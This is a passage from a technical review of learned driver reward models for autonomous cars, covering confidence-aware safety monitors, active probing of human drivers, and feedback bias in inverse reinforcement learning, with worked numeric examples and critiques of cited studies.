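Always predicting that the driver will stay in their lane would be right 78.5% of the time, which is better than every model in the table. Song replies that the models were tuned to find the rarer cut-ins, which lowers their accuracy somewhat. This is a fair defence, since the constant prediction finds no cut-ins, and a precision of 51.0% is well above the 21.5% of cases that were cut-ins. But the tuning also makes the models overestimate how likely a cut-in is, so a planner would have to correct their probabilities before using them. Even the model with the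 highest recall missed half of the cut-ins.

The physics-based model probably did better than its precision of 4.4% suggests. According to Song, it correctly identified 39.0% of the cut-ins and 74.3% of the other cases. If 21.5% of the cases were cut-ins, its precision must have been about 29%. A precision of 4.4% would make sense only if about 3% of its test cases were cut-ins. The best learned model would still be more precise, but by a factor of less than two instead of the eleven that Song reports. (The 5.3% in the last row has the same problem.)

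Song also presents the learned weights as evidence of what drivers care about. Three of these weights equal exactly 2.000, the highest value the fit allowed, so they show that safety, comfort and efficiency matter in the expected direction, but not how much they matter.

None of this tests whether a driver will make room for another driver. The data in *General-purpose LLMs as Models of Human Driver Behavior* (2026) are more suitable, because they come from pairs of people in a simulator who approached a merge point where neither had right of way and used only their pedals to settle who went first. The study puts two language models, OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, in the same situation without training them for it. Researchers could test a learned reward the same way.

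### Fitting each driver separately

Huang and colleagues argue that learned rewards work better when each driver has their own. Their model also differs from the one Siebinga and colleagues tested in ways that should prevent many of the crashes in that test. Huang and colleagues' model looks five seconds ahead and measures risk by the time gap between cars instead of the distance. They also set the collision weight to a large negative value by hand, because this predicted driving better than a learned weight did.

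Researchers used learned rewards to predict where 100 highway drivers would be after five seconds. The average error was 2.07 metres with each driver's own reward weights and 2.68 metres with weights shared by all drivers. Standard rules for car following and lane changing gave an error of 4.50 metres, and assuming a constant velocity gave 4.99 metres.

The comparison favours the learned rewards, because Huang and colleagues scored their model on the best of its three most likely trajectories but scored the standard rules on only one. It also favours individual weights over shared ones, because the individual weights were tested partly on driving they had already been fitted to. The researchers cut 50 heavily overlapping five-second clips from about a minute of each person's driving, then divided the clips at random between training and testing.

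One of their features measures how much a manoeuvre makes other drivers brake. Leaving it out raised the error from 2.07 to 2.20 metres with individual weights, and from 2.68 to 3.41 metres with shared ones. This agrees with the evidence from Sun and colleagues that a courtesy feature improves predictions.

A robot that meets a stranger on the highway can't fit individual weights this way. Huang and colleagues needed 35 clips of each driver and about 18 minutes of computing, so the error with shared weights is a better guide to what the robot could achieve. The survey *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (2025) describes an alternative in which the robot learns several reward functions in advance and switches between them. *A Forward-Inverse Dynamic Game Framework for Enhanced Multi-Agent Trajectory Planning* (2026) instead trains a neural network to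 compute each agent's weights from the agents' paths and, where available, a map. This could be fast enough for a short encounter, but the HighD test shows that individual weights aren't enough if the features are wrong.

### Trusting the model only while it fits

Another defence of learned rewards is that they can be useful even though they will sometimes be wrong. Swamy, Schulz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Model Learning in HRI*, write that a robot's assumptions about people "inevitably will be" wrong in practice. The robot can still use a model based on those assumptions if it detects when the model stops working.

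In *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018) treat a person's apparent rationality, β, as a measure of confidence in the model. β multiplies the whole reward in the maximum entropy formula, so when it is close to zero, the model gives all the person's possible actions nearly equal probability. The robot keeps the reward weights fixed and updates its estimate of β as it watches the person. They demonstrated the method with a drone flying around a person.

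In the running example, a driver should slow to 0.8 when the robot moves over by 0.4. With β = 1, the standard deviation of their speed is 0.1, and with β = 0.1 it is 0.32. Suppose the robot starts out considering both values of β equally likely, and the driver stays at 1. β = 0.1 is then about twice as likely as β = 1. After three such independent observations, it is seven times as likely, and the robot should stop relying on the driver to slow down.

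*Safety Assurances for Human-Robot Interaction via Confidence-aware Game-theoretic Human Models* (Tian, Sun and colleagues, 2021) applied the idea to cars. Its safety monitor is a program that overrides the planner when a collision is about to become unavoidable. A conventional monitor guards against everything the driver could physically do, so it keeps interrupting reasonable merges. The paper's monitor ignores actions that are very unlikely under a learned reward. When confidence in its predictions falls, they spread out until the monitor is again guarding against nearly everything the driver could do.

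Tian and colleagues simulated 20 encounters at a roundabout with each type of driver. With a driver who followed the model, the override rate fell from 23.3 under the conventional monitor to 4.7, and the robot's reward rose by 28%. With a distracted driver who ignored the robot, the rate hardly changed, from 42.1 to 41.7. The robot collided with neither driver. When the researchers removed the confidence estimate but kept the driver model, the robot collided with the distracted driver in 25% of encounters.

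They also replayed 200 recorded encounters between real drivers. Their monitor was less cautious than the conventional one, but it would still have interrupted some of the drivers. Because the recorded drivers could not react to the monitor, the replay tests how cautious it is, not what would happen if it intervened.

Confidence estimates make a bad driver model safer but no more useful. With the distracted driver, the robot's reward was only 0.06% higher than under the conventional monitor. If the learned reward were wrong about most drivers, the robot would usually drive as cautiously as if it had no model. The estimate also depends on the robot having seen the driver in a relevant situation. A driver who has been cruising in their lane may fit the model perfectly and still refuse to brake for a merging car, which the robot would discover only after it had started to move over.

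## How can the robot test a driver to learn the reward during an encounter?

The robot can move over slightly and watch whether the driver reacts. People do this too. Sadigh and colleagues describe a driver who needs to change lanes and gently edges over to find out whether the driver alongside will brake. Their planner chooses tests of this kind, called probes.

The planner in the earlier sections uses one fixed reward for every driver. Sadigh writes that this worked well in the study with ten people but is bound to cause problems in general. Some drivers are more defensive than the learned model, and others wouldn't brake for a merging car. The same person may also drive differently when distracted by a phone. A confidence estimate like Tian and colleagues' can show that the learned reward no longer fits, but not which reward would fit better.

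### Keeping several rewards in mind

Let θ be the weights in the driver's reward. The robot can observe the cars' positions and speeds but not θ, so the task is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). A robot that could solve the POMDP exactly would probe a driver only if it expected the knowledge to improve its later driving enough to outweigh the probe's disadvantages. Solving it exactly is intractable for driving. Most earlier planners therefore watched the driver, updated an estimate of θ, and planned as if there were nothing more to learn, so their calculations included no benefit from probing.

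Sadigh and colleagues' robot keeps a belief b(θ), which is a probability for each set of weights it considers. After each human action u_H, it applies Bayes' rule:

new b(θ) = b(θ) · P(u_H | x, u_R, θ) / Σ b(θ′) · P(u_H | x, u_R, θ′)

The sum runs over all the candidates θ′. P is the maximum entropy formula, so a driver's action that scores badly under θ counts against θ. P also depends on the robot's own action u_R, so the robot can affect how much it learns. Considering every possible set of weights would be intractable, so Sadigh suggests using a few representative ones. The experiments used two sets, one for an attentive driver and one for a distracted driver.

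Suppose the robot starts out considering the two types equally likely. The probabilities in this table are invented.

| Robot's action | Driver's response | Probability if attentive | Probability if distracted | New belief in "attentive" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays in lane | Holds speed | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.50 |
| Stays in lane | Slows | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.50 |
| Nudges over | Slows | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.89 |
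| Nudges over | Holds speed | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.18 |

If the driver slows after a nudge, for example, the new belief is 0.5·0.8/(0.5·0.8 + 0.5·0.1) = 0.89. While the robot stays in its lane, both types behave alike, so it can't tell them apart however long it watches.

### Rewarding the robot for learning

To make the robot probe, Sadigh and colleagues reward it for becoming less uncertain. They measure uncertainty by the entropy of the belief, H(b) = −Σ b(θ) log b(θ). With logarithms to base 2, an even split between two types has an entropy of 1, and certainty has an entropy of 0. The robot's reward becomes

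r = r_R + λ[H(old belief) − H(new belief)]

where r_R is the usual reward for safety and progress, and λ sets how much information counts. They chose λ by experiment. To evaluate a plan, the robot works out the belief that would follow each type's best response, and averages over the types.

In the table, each type of driver can respond in two ways, so the average includes both responses. After a nudge, the driver slows 45% of the time, which leaves an entropy of 0.50, and holds speed 55% of the time, which leaves 0.68. The average is 0.60, so the expected fall in entropy is 0.40. If the nudge lowers the robot's reward for safety and progress by 0.3, it is worth making when λ is above 0.75. But if the robot is already 95% sure that the driver is attentive, the expected fall is only 0.08, and the same nudge is worth making only if λ is nearly 4 or higher.

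A probe also has to be large enough to produce a visible difference between drivers. In the running example, suppose an attentive driver has s = 0.5 and a distracted one has s = 0, and both drivers' speeds have a standard deviation of 0.1. If the robot moves over by 0.1, it expects a speed of 0.95 from an attentive driver and 1 from a distracted one. Observing 0.95 would raise its belief that the driver is attentive only from 50% to 53%. If it moves over by 0.4 and observes the 0.8 expected from an attentive driver, its belief rises to 88%, but the driver has lost a fifth of their speed.

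The entropy term rewards the robot even for information it doesn't need. A robot with no reason to change lanes would be rewarded as much for testing its neighbour as one about to merge. An exact POMDP solution would not have this problem. Sadigh and colleagues acknowledge that estimating the driver's state is not the end goal, and claim only that their method estimates it better.

### Three probes

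The planner produced a different probe in each of three simulated scenarios:

- **Nudging into a lane.** The robot edges towards a driver in the next lane. An attentive driver brakes or speeds up to avoid it, while a distracted one may carry on and get closer.
- **Braking in front.** The robot slows down ahead of a driver in its own lane. An attentive driver slows too, while a distracted one has more trouble keeping a safe distance.
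- **Inching into a junction.** The robot creeps forward. An attentive driver slows down, while a distracted one doesn't.

For comparison, a passive robot updated its belief in the same way but got no reward for gaining information. It stayed in its lane, drove straight on, or waited at the junction. With simulated drivers, it sometimes mistook a distracted driver for an attentive one, or the reverse.

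Sadigh and colleagues learned one generic reward from simulator demonstrations, then adjusted its collision-avoidance weights by hand to create an attentive and a distracted driver, with lower weights for the distracted one. This is a crude model of distraction, because someone looking at a phone presumably dislikes crashing as much as anyone else but notices the danger later. With lower collision weights, the model predicts a weak reaction, whereas a real distracted driver might look up and brake hard.

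Sorting drivers into these two types also doesn't show whether a driver will let the robot in, which is what a merging robot most needs to know. An attentive driver may speed up to close the gap. The robot would then correctly conclude that the driver is paying attention, but it still couldn't merge.

A probe can also help the driver. In another of Sadigh's simulations, the robot had to find out whether the driver beside it wanted to enter its lane. The robot slowed and moved aside to make room, and a driver who wanted to merge began to do so. That driver finished merging sooner than with a passive robot, although the robot had no reward for helping.

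### The study with attentive and distracted drivers

Sadigh and colleagues tested the three probes on six men and two women aged 21 to 26, all with at least two years of driving experience. They used the same kind of simulator as in the study with ten people. Each person drove against both the active and the passive robot, once while watching the road and avoiding collisions, and once while playing a game on a mobile phone. The researchers recorded the probability that the robot assigned to the driver being attentive.

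This probability averaged 0.66 when people were attentive and 0.34 when they were distracted (F = 3080.3, p < 0.0001). The estimates distinguished the two conditions, but these averages combine both robots, so they don't measure how much the probes helped.

The active robot assigned a higher probability to "attentive" than the passive robot did when people were attentive, and a lower one when they were distracted. The interaction between robot type and driver attentiveness was significant (F = 1444.8), as were all the differences between the four conditions (p < 0.0001). Probing therefore made the estimates more accurate for both kinds of driving.

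The robot also changed its behaviour as it learned. With distracted drivers, it moved back into its own lane, braked less sharply in front of them, and stopped or backed up at the junction.

As in the earlier study, the F statistics come from many measurements of a few people. Playing a phone game is also an extreme distraction, and a daydreaming driver would be harder to identify. The study measured the accuracy of the robot's belief about the driver, but not whether the robot completed its trips faster or more safely. However, *Planning for cars that coordinate with people* reports that probing improves efficiency as well as estimation.

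### Problems with probing

In experiments, Sadigh found that the robot's nominal reward, which balanced safety against reaching its goal, was not good enough. The robot sometimes came dangerously close to the human's car or even hit it. It also drove off the road and swerved within its lane. These failures matter for probing because the planner relies on the same reward to keep its probes safe. Probing is also most dangerous with a distracted driver, since the robot moves towards someone who may not react.

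Sadigh and colleagues assume that θ stays fixed during the encounter but acknowledge that it might change. If a driver picks up a phone halfway through, a robot already confident that the driver is attentive will be slow to detect the change. With the probabilities in the table, a robot that was 99% sure the driver was attentive would have to see three nudges in a row fail before it considered the two types about equally likely.

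The probe itself might also change the driver. Sadigh and colleagues suggest that a defensive driver could become more aggressive when the robot probes them. The robot would then be wrong about how the driver had behaved before the probe, although it might be right about how they would behave next. (Whether such changes last beyond one encounter is a further question.)

They also did not test whether people accept being probed. An attentive driver who brakes for a nudge loses time, and the robot may not merge afterwards. To the driver, the probe may look like a lane change that the robot started and abandoned.

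Drivers may also interpret a probe as a sign of what the robot intends to do. *Pride and Prejudice* (2026) models a lane change as two-way communication, in which the robot learns the driver's preferences while its movements affect what the driver believes. A nudge meant only to gather information could therefore convince the driver that the robot is moving into their lane.

### Learning what passive observation cannot reveal

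Passive observation can be misleading even when it lasts a long time. Wang, Lyu and Dolan (2023), in *Active Probing and Influencing Human Behaviors Via Autonomous Agents*, simulated a driver who wanted to go at 25 m/s but was stuck behind a robot car travelling at 20 m/s. A robot that only watched saw the driver going no faster than itself and, after 50 seconds, estimated their preferred speed at 19.86 m/s. A robot that alternated five seconds of watching with five seconds of probing estimated 23.56 m/s. The passive robot's own driving had limited what it could learn by watching. Probing can fix this by creating a situation in which drivers with different preferences behave differently.

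In a second simulation, the robot estimated how large a gap the driver liked to keep. After 70 seconds, the probing robot estimated about 48 metres and the passive one about 109. Wang and colleagues had no exact true value to compare these with, but cars in the NGSIM recordings kept an average gap of about 42 metres at a similar speed.

The simulated driver used a standard car-following formula, not the reward the robot was using to interpret them, which counts in the method's favour. But a robot may follow the same car for a minute on a highway, while Fisac and colleagues estimate that a lane change takes only about 1.5 seconds, so a merging robot would have to learn much faster.

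### Limiting the risk and knowing when to stop

Chakravarty, Dolan and Lyu (2026), in *Multimodal Belief-Space Covariance Steering with Active Probing and Influence for Interactive Driving*, add a limit on risk. Their robot keeps a belief over a driver's intentions, such as yielding or merging aggressively, and over different ways of carrying out each one. It rules out actions if the average cost of the worst simulated outcomes is too high. (The printed formula for the probing objective has the wrong sign, since minimising it would make the robot more uncertain.)

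In 500 simulated merges per planner, their robot succeeded 96% of the time, compared with 82% for the 2023 planner by Wang, Lyu and Dolan. Its merges took 2.0 seconds on average, compared with 6.8 for the other planner. However, the simulated drivers reacted predictably to probes, which makes both learning and merging easier. The method still failed in some dense, very fast traffic, where the robot had little room to probe. Its probes sometimes didn't reveal that a driver was aggressive, and some of these merges ended in a crash.

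Their robot tries to influence the driver while learning about them, which makes its belief harder to interpret. In one simulated merge, the most likely intention changes from aggressive to neutral to cooperative as the robot persuades the driver to yield. By the end, "cooperative" describes how the driver acts under pressure from the robot, which may differ from how they would act without it.

Wang, Chakravarty and Lyu (2026), in *When to Probe and When to Act*, use the same measure of uncertainty to decide both how much to probe and how much room to leave. They describe the driver with one number, from cooperative to aggressive. If P is the variance of the robot's estimate of this number, its clarity is

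c = 1/(1 + P)

The planner adds a penalty proportional to 1 − c, where c is clarity, averaged over its horizon. It also requires a safety margin that grows in proportion to the uncertainty P. A more uncertain robot therefore has more reason to probe the driver but must also keep a larger margin. Both effects shrink as P falls. Halving P from 1 to 0.5 raises clarity by 0.17, but halving it from 0.1 to 0.05 raises clarity by only 0.04.

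This limits how much the robot will give up for information. In the planner's model, clarity never falls during a plan, so the average penalty is at most λ(1 − c), where c is the current clarity. The robot will accept higher costs elsewhere only up to the penalty it could avoid, so probing can add at most λ(1 − c) to those costs, plus any solver error. This bound covers only the cost that the robot's model predicts, and a real driver's response could make the actual cost higher. The bound also assumes that the driver's characteristic stays fixed, as in the 2016 work.

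Wang and colleagues argue that earlier controllers either needed an explicit threshold to stop probing or probed for too long. The entropy term already fades as the robot becomes more certain, falling from 0.40 to 0.08 in the worked example. Their method is more distinctive for shrinking the safety margin at the same time.

They ran 500 simulations per method in each of two scenarios:

| Method | Merge: success | Merge: collisions | Intersection: success | Intersection: collisions |
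|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity-based planner | 94.6% | 1.2% | 93.2% | 1.4% |
| Best rival (D-MPPI) | 92.6% | 1.4% | 91.6% | 1.6% |
| Adapted Sadigh planner | 86.6% | 3.0% | 84.4% | 3.2% |

The new planner's advantage over the adapted Sadigh planner is too large to be chance. But in the merges, the adapted planner used less than a tenth of the new planner's control effort, which suggests that it hardly probed, so it may be a poor test of Sadigh's idea. D-MPPI, which also takes account of what its actions will reveal about other drivers, came much closer to the new planner's performance. In merging, the two differed by ten successes out of 500, which could easily be chance, and D-MPPI finished sooner.

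A second set of 2,880 simulations separated the effects of the method's two parts. Adding the adaptive margin to probing raised the robot's success rate from 88.2% to 92.9% and cut its collision rate from 2.1% to 0.9%. A robot with a fixed safety margin had the lowest collision rate, 0.5%, but took 7.9 seconds on average instead of 5.6. All these tests involved one simulated driver at a time. The solver took 0.32 seconds in the merges, longer than the 0.1-second time step, so the planner is not yet fast enough for a real car.

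### Leading people to a revealing choice

A robot can also learn about people by leading them to a situation in which their next choice gives away what they want. Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2026), in *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition*, call such situations critical decision points. To find them, the robot predicts what a person would do next under each possible goal, and adds up the differences between every pair of predictions:

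M(s) = Σ D(π_i, π_j)

Here π_i gives the probabilities of the person's next actions in state s if they have goal i, and D measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. If the person would act the same way whatever their goal, M is zero and the robot learns nothing about the goal by watching their next action.

Ghose and colleagues tested this in a simulated kitchen, where a robot and a simulated person took turns to prepare one of 30 dishes. Only the person knew which dish. The robot searched four moves ahead for actions that would be useful for many dishes and also lead the person to a choice that helped reveal the right one. For example, it might fetch something that both a salad and a stew need, then see whether the person puts the kale in the bowl or the pan.

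A dish took 18.7 steps on average if neither the robot nor its partner wasted a move. Averaged over the 30 dishes and three trials, Ghose and colleagues' method added 0.70 steps. An adapted version of Sadigh and colleagues' 2016 method added 7.02, and Bayesian Delegation, which infers goals without seeking revealing choices, added 11.0. The robot using the adapted 2016 method often committed to specific ingredients too early, for example by fetching an onion for a smoothie. This supports the earlier criticism that a reward for reducing uncertainty can favour actions that don't help with the task. The result is weaker evidence about how the 2016 method performs on roads, because Ghose and colleagues had to convert a continuous driving planner into one that takes turns in a kitchen.

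They also tested the idea in hide-and-seek, where the hider follows one of several routes and the seeker doesn't know which. The seeker shows itself so that the hider flees towards a key decision point, then moves out of sight and watches which way the hider goes. With real wheeled robots, the seeker caught the hider in 27 time steps on average. It took 39 steps longer when it explored at random and 24 steps longer when it only tried to get closer. A researcher controlled the hider, and a researcher also played the human partner in two demonstrations with a real kitchen robot, so neither test shows how people who don't know the method would respond.

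A robot car could use the same approach by opening a gap and watching whether the driver takes it, as in Sadigh's simulation of a driver who might want to merge. But Ghose and colleagues assume that people take turns, make no mistakes, never change their goal, and choose it from a list the robot already has. Drivers act continuously and can wait. A driver who doesn't take the gap may not want it, or may not have noticed it yet.

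## How does the robot's influence bias later reward inference?

A probe changes what a driver does so that the robot can learn from the response. But a robot car also influences drivers when it isn't trying to learn, so its recordings contain behaviour that it helped to cause. If engineers fit the next driver reward to those recordings, they create a feedback loop in which the current reward estimate shapes the robot's plan, the plan shapes the driver's behaviour, and that behaviour becomes data for the next estimate.

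Sadigh's original demonstrations used scripted cars, so the robot didn't influence the drivers it learned from. A company that regularly refitted its driver model to recordings from its own robot cars would be learning from drivers those cars had influenced. *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Interaction Scenarios via Bi-level Optimization* (2026) points out that existing IRL methods generally assume the learner only watches, so they don't suit a learner whose behaviour affects the person it is learning from.

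I found no direct measurement of the resulting bias in driving or human-robot data. The reasons to take it seriously come mostly from theorems and from calculations like those below, which use the running example, and the observed evidence is indirect.

### Influence does no harm if the fit accounts for it

The maximum entropy formula, as Dragan writes it, gives the probability of the driver's actions given a particular robot plan. In the running example, the driver's speed averages 1 − s·a. If the robot moves over by 0.25 and the driver slows to 0.875, the fit attributes the slowing to the robot and returns the correct value, s = 0.5.

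This works even if the robot used an earlier estimate of s to decide how far to move. Suppose that in encounter t the robot moves over by a_t and the driver's speed is v_t. The probability of the whole record is the product, over all encounters, of

P(a_t | earlier encounters) · P(v_t | a_t, w)

The first factor describes how the planner chooses a. It does not contain the driver's weights w, so it is the same for every candidate w and does not affect which one fits best.

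The argument fails if the robot chooses a_t after seeing v_t. Suppose a driver ignores the robot completely, so s = 0, and drives at 0.9 half the time and at 1.1 the other half. If the robot moves over by 0.4 only when the driver is slow, the recorded speed is 0.9 whenever a = 0.4 and 1.1 whenever a = 0. The line through these points is v = 1.1 − 0.5a, so the fit returns s = 0.5 even though the true value is 0.

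A receding-horizon robot always reacts in this way, since it replans after every observation. The formula for a whole trajectory treats the robot's plan as fixed in advance, which was true of Sadigh's scripted cars but not of a car that responds to the driver. Engineers can avoid the problem by predicting the driver's actions one time step at a time, using only the state of the road and what the robot had done by then.

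### When the fit leaves out the robot's action

Suppose engineers fit the reward −w(v − v0)², where v0 is the driver's preferred speed. This reward has no term for the robot, so if the robot slows a driver to 0.875 by moving over 0.25, the driver appears to prefer 0.875.

The mistake carries over into the next plan. In the merging example, the robot's reward was 1.5a − a² − a·v. A planner that expects the driver to stay at v0 chooses a = (1.5 − v0)/2. If the driver really prefers a speed of 1 and has s = 0.5, and engineers refit v0 after every round, this is what happens:

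| Round | Preferred speed in the model | Robot moves over by | Driver's actual speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.875 |
| 2 | 0.875 | 0.313 | 0.844 |
| 3 | 0.844 | 0.328 | 0.836 |
| Limit | 0.833 | 0.333 | 0.833 |

Each refit makes the driver look happier to go slowly, so the robot moves over further, which slows the driver more. The process settles at the game's Nash equilibrium, where the robot moves over by a third. At that point the model predicts the driver's speed exactly, so engineers who checked its predictions against new recordings would find nothing wrong.

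The fitted reward also misses the driver's loss from the merge. If both of the driver's true weights are 1, the merge lowers their reward by 0.056 compared with when the robot stays out of the way. Under the fitted reward, the driver is going at their preferred speed and loses nothing, so a courtesy term based on it would never restrain the robot.

Including the robot's action in the driver model corrects this bias. *Identifying Driver Interactions via Conditional Behavior Prediction* (2021) frames the prediction problem as "If I take action X, what will agent B do?" and trains its model with the future paths of some of the cars as extra inputs. *Probabilistic Prediction of Interactive Driving Behavior via Hierarchical Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) also conditions on the robot's plan, using a learned reward to predict both the driver's discrete decision and the trajectory that follows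 from it.

According to *INTERACT*, most existing prediction models forecast from past movements alone and leave out the robot's plan. *INTERACT* adapts an existing predictor to take the plan into account, without retraining it.

There is some empirical evidence that the omission matters. *Conditional Predictive Behavior Planning with Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Human-like Autonomous Driving* (2022) tested several prediction models in the same planner on the same driving scenes. The planner did better when its predictions took the robot's plan into account, and about as well as one that knew the recorded futures of the surrounding cars. This shows that conditioning predictions on the plan improves planning, but it doesn't measure the error in a learned reward. The recorded futures are also a weaker benchmark than they seem, because the surrounding cars were responding to the recorded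 car's path rather than the planner's.

Even with the robot's recorded path as an input, a model can infer the wrong cause. The recorded car was also reacting to its neighbours, so the model can learn that merging makes drivers slow down when the car actually merged because they had slowed down.

### When the robot's behaviour varies too little

A fit that includes the robot's action can still fail if the robot always does the same thing. Suppose the driver's average speed is v0 − s·a, where a is how far the robot moves over and both v0 and s are unknown. If the robot always moves over by 0.25 and the driver's speed averages 0.875, the driver could be a responsive one who prefers a speed of 1 and has s = 0.5, or an unresponsive one who prefers 0.875 and has s = 0.

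A responsive driver with weights of 25 and 25 and an unresponsive driver with weights of 50 and 0 both have speeds with a standard deviation of 0.1, so the spread of the speeds can't tell them apart. Even a million recordings at a = 0.25 would fit both drivers equally well, yet at a = 0.5 the responsive driver would slow to 0.75 while the other stayed at 0.875.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove a general version of this. They consider an agent that follows a maximum entropy rule in a world with a finite number of states, and suppose that an observer knows exactly how likely the agent is to take each action u in each state x. Write π(u|x) for these probabilities and T(x′|x,u) for the probability that action u leads to state x′. For any function V that assigns a number to each state, the reward

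f(x,u) = τ log π(u|x) + V(x) − γ Σ T(x′|x,u) V(x′)

produces exactly the observed behaviour. Here τ sets how random the agent is, γ is how much it discounts the future, and the sum runs over the possible next states. The observer can choose V freely, so the reward has one undetermined number for every state, however long the observer watches. But if the observer also sees the same agent in a second environment whose transition probabilities are different enough, the reward becomes identifiable up to a constant.

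Cao and colleagues connect this to the economist Robert Lucas's 1976 argument that a model fitted to people's behaviour under one policy can fail when the policy changes, because people change their decisions in response. A driver model fitted under one version of a robot's planner could fail in the same way when engineers update the planner.

For a driver, the robot is part of the environment. *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games* (2021) formalizes this. Once the learner commits to a policy, the expert faces an ordinary single-agent problem whose transition probabilities depend on that policy. If the robot never changes its policy, the driver therefore faces only one environment. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) requires at least two sufficiently different environments to identify the reward,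 or one that changes over time, as long as the person's reward stays fixed and the person adapts to the changes.

Simulations by Chan and colleagues show that behaviour can reveal little about the reward behind it. Their driver who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way whatever the reward. When they applied Levine and Koltun's method to this driver, the recovered weights had a cosine similarity of only 0.35 with the true ones, where 1 would mean exactly the right proportions. For a driver who planned three steps ahead, the similarity was 0.999. Yet a car that optimised the poorly recovered reward achieved a normalised return of 0.86, compared with 0.94 for a car that optimised the reward recovered from the three-step driver.

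There is also evidence from human drivers. In a study by Sadigh and colleagues, the recorded trajectories of attentive and distracted drivers differed much more when the robot probed them than when it did not. The study compared levels of attention, though, and did not refit rewards to the robot's own data.

### Wrong estimates that the robot never corrects

The robot can get stuck with a wrong estimate when that estimate keeps it from varying its behaviour. With the reward −a² − v, the planner chooses a = s/2. If it starts with the estimate s = 0, it stays out of the driver's path and predicts a speed of 1. The driver then drives at 1 whatever the true value of s, so the robot never sees evidence that its estimate is wrong.

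Borkar and Varaiya (1979), in *Adaptive control of Markov chains, I*, proved a theorem about this kind of trap. They studied a system whose next state depends, with some randomness, on its current state and the controller's action. The transition probabilities also depend on an unknown parameter α, which belongs to a finite set that includes the true value α0. For each value of α there is a control law φ(α), chosen in advance. At every step, the controller finds the maximum likelihood estimate of α and uses the law for that estimate. They showed that the estimate converges to some value α* for which, under the same control law φ(α*),

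P(next state | α*, φ(α*)) = P(next state | α0, φ(α*))

The final estimate therefore correctly predicts what happens under the final control law, but it may be wrong about what would happen under another. Control theorists call this closed-loop identification.

*Optimistic World Models* (Mete, Sheikh and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier result by Mandl that the estimate is certain to reach the truth if any two candidate models make different predictions for every state and every action. The running example doesn't meet this condition, because all values of s predict the same speed when a = 0.

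Observations correct some mistaken estimates but not others. Suppose the only candidates are s = 0 and s = 0.5. If the driver ignores the robot and the estimate is 0.5, the robot moves over by 0.25, predicts 0.875, and observes speeds around 1, so the estimate soon changes. If the driver is responsive and the estimate is 0, nothing corrects it, and the robot gets a reward of −1 when it could get −0.9375. Mete and colleagues show that, in general, the reward the controller expects in the limit equals the reward it gets, which is no higher than the best it could get if it knew the truth. Lasting mistakes can therefore make the controller too pessimistic about the reward it could get, but not too optimistic.

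Chance alone can start the trap. Suppose the robot knows that the driver prefers a speed of 1, moves over by 0.25 once, and estimates s from the driver's speed in that encounter. If the speed has a standard deviation of 0.1, the estimate has a standard deviation of 0.4. If the true value is 0.5, the estimate is zero or below about 11% of the time, and the robot then stays in its lane permanently. Robots whose first estimates are too high keep moving over and correct their estimates. Across a large fleet, the average estimate would therefore be too low, even though every robot used the right formula on its own data.

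The economics paper *Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (Levine and Fudenberg, 1993) defines an equilibrium in which each player's strategy is a best response to their beliefs about the others, and those beliefs are correct about everything that happens along the equilibrium path. Players' beliefs about what would happen off that path can be wrong, because they never see anything that contradicts them. A robot that stays in its lane because it wrongly expects the driver to ignore it is in such an equilibrium. Its strategy isn't part of a Nash equilibrium of the game in which it moves first, because it would do better by moving over by 0.25.

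Dekel, Fudenberg and Levine narrow the definition by having players use what they know about their opponents' payoffs when forming beliefs about moves nobody makes. This would help a robot car somewhat, because engineers know that drivers dislike crashes and can reject s = 0 without waiting for the robot to collect evidence. But they can't tell from that knowledge whether s is 0.3 or 0.6.

### Varying what the robot does

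In the running example, data from two different values of a are enough to identify both v0 and s. If the driver's speed averages m1 when the robot moves over by a1, and m2 when it moves over by a2, then

s = (m1 − m2)/(a2 − a1)

The two values of a have to be far enough apart to estimate s precisely. With ten encounters at a = 0.25 and ten at a = 0.3, the standard error of s is about 0.9, which is too large for the estimate to be useful. With ten at a = 0 and ten at a = 0.5, it is about 0.09.

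The robot can sometimes vary a by intruding less. If it has always moved over by 0.25, it can learn just as much by staying out of the way as by moving over by 0.5, because the responsive and unresponsive drivers' speeds differ by 0.125 either way. Staying out of the way also doesn't inconvenience the driver. But a robot that has always kept a = 0 has to intrude on somebody to learn anything about s.

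Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, let the learner run experiments by choosing the environments in which it watches an agent. If the learner can set any transition probabilities, a logarithmic number of experiments reveals as much about the reward as is theoretically possible. When it must choose from a fixed list instead, picking the most informative experiment each time is close to the best strategy. A robot car must choose from such a list, and safety makes the list short. The information-gain planners in the previous section choose their experiments in a similar way.

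Kumar and Becker's 1982 method, which Mete and colleagues build on, corrects the bias differently, by adding a bonus to the likelihood of models under which the controller could get a high reward. The bonus's weight falls to zero, but more slowly than one over the number of observations. In the running example, the robot's highest possible reward is −1 + s²/4, so when the data leave s undetermined, the bonus favours a high value of s. The robot then moves over, and if the driver doesn't slow down, the estimate of s falls. Kumar and Becker proved that, in an averaged sense, both the model and the policy converge to the right ones.

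On a road, though, this method would make the robot act most boldly around the drivers it has the least data on. Mete and colleagues tested their version on video games and simulated control tasks, where failed experiments can't hurt anyone. A robot car would need a separate safety limit, which might rule out some of the experiments that the guarantee depends on.

Engineers can also pool data from many drivers, but this can badly bias the estimates if the robot adjusts its behaviour to each one. Suppose one driver has s = 1 and another has s = 0.25, both prefer a speed of 1, and the robot already knows this. It moves over by 0.5 in front of the first, who slows to 0.5, and by 0.125 in front of the second, who slows to 0.969. A single line through both points gives s = 1.25 and a preferred speed of 1.125, both higher than either driver's true values, because the fit treats a difference between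 the drivers as a response to the robot. Engineers can prevent this by fitting separate weights for each driver, or by having the robot pick the value of a at random some of the time, within safe limits.

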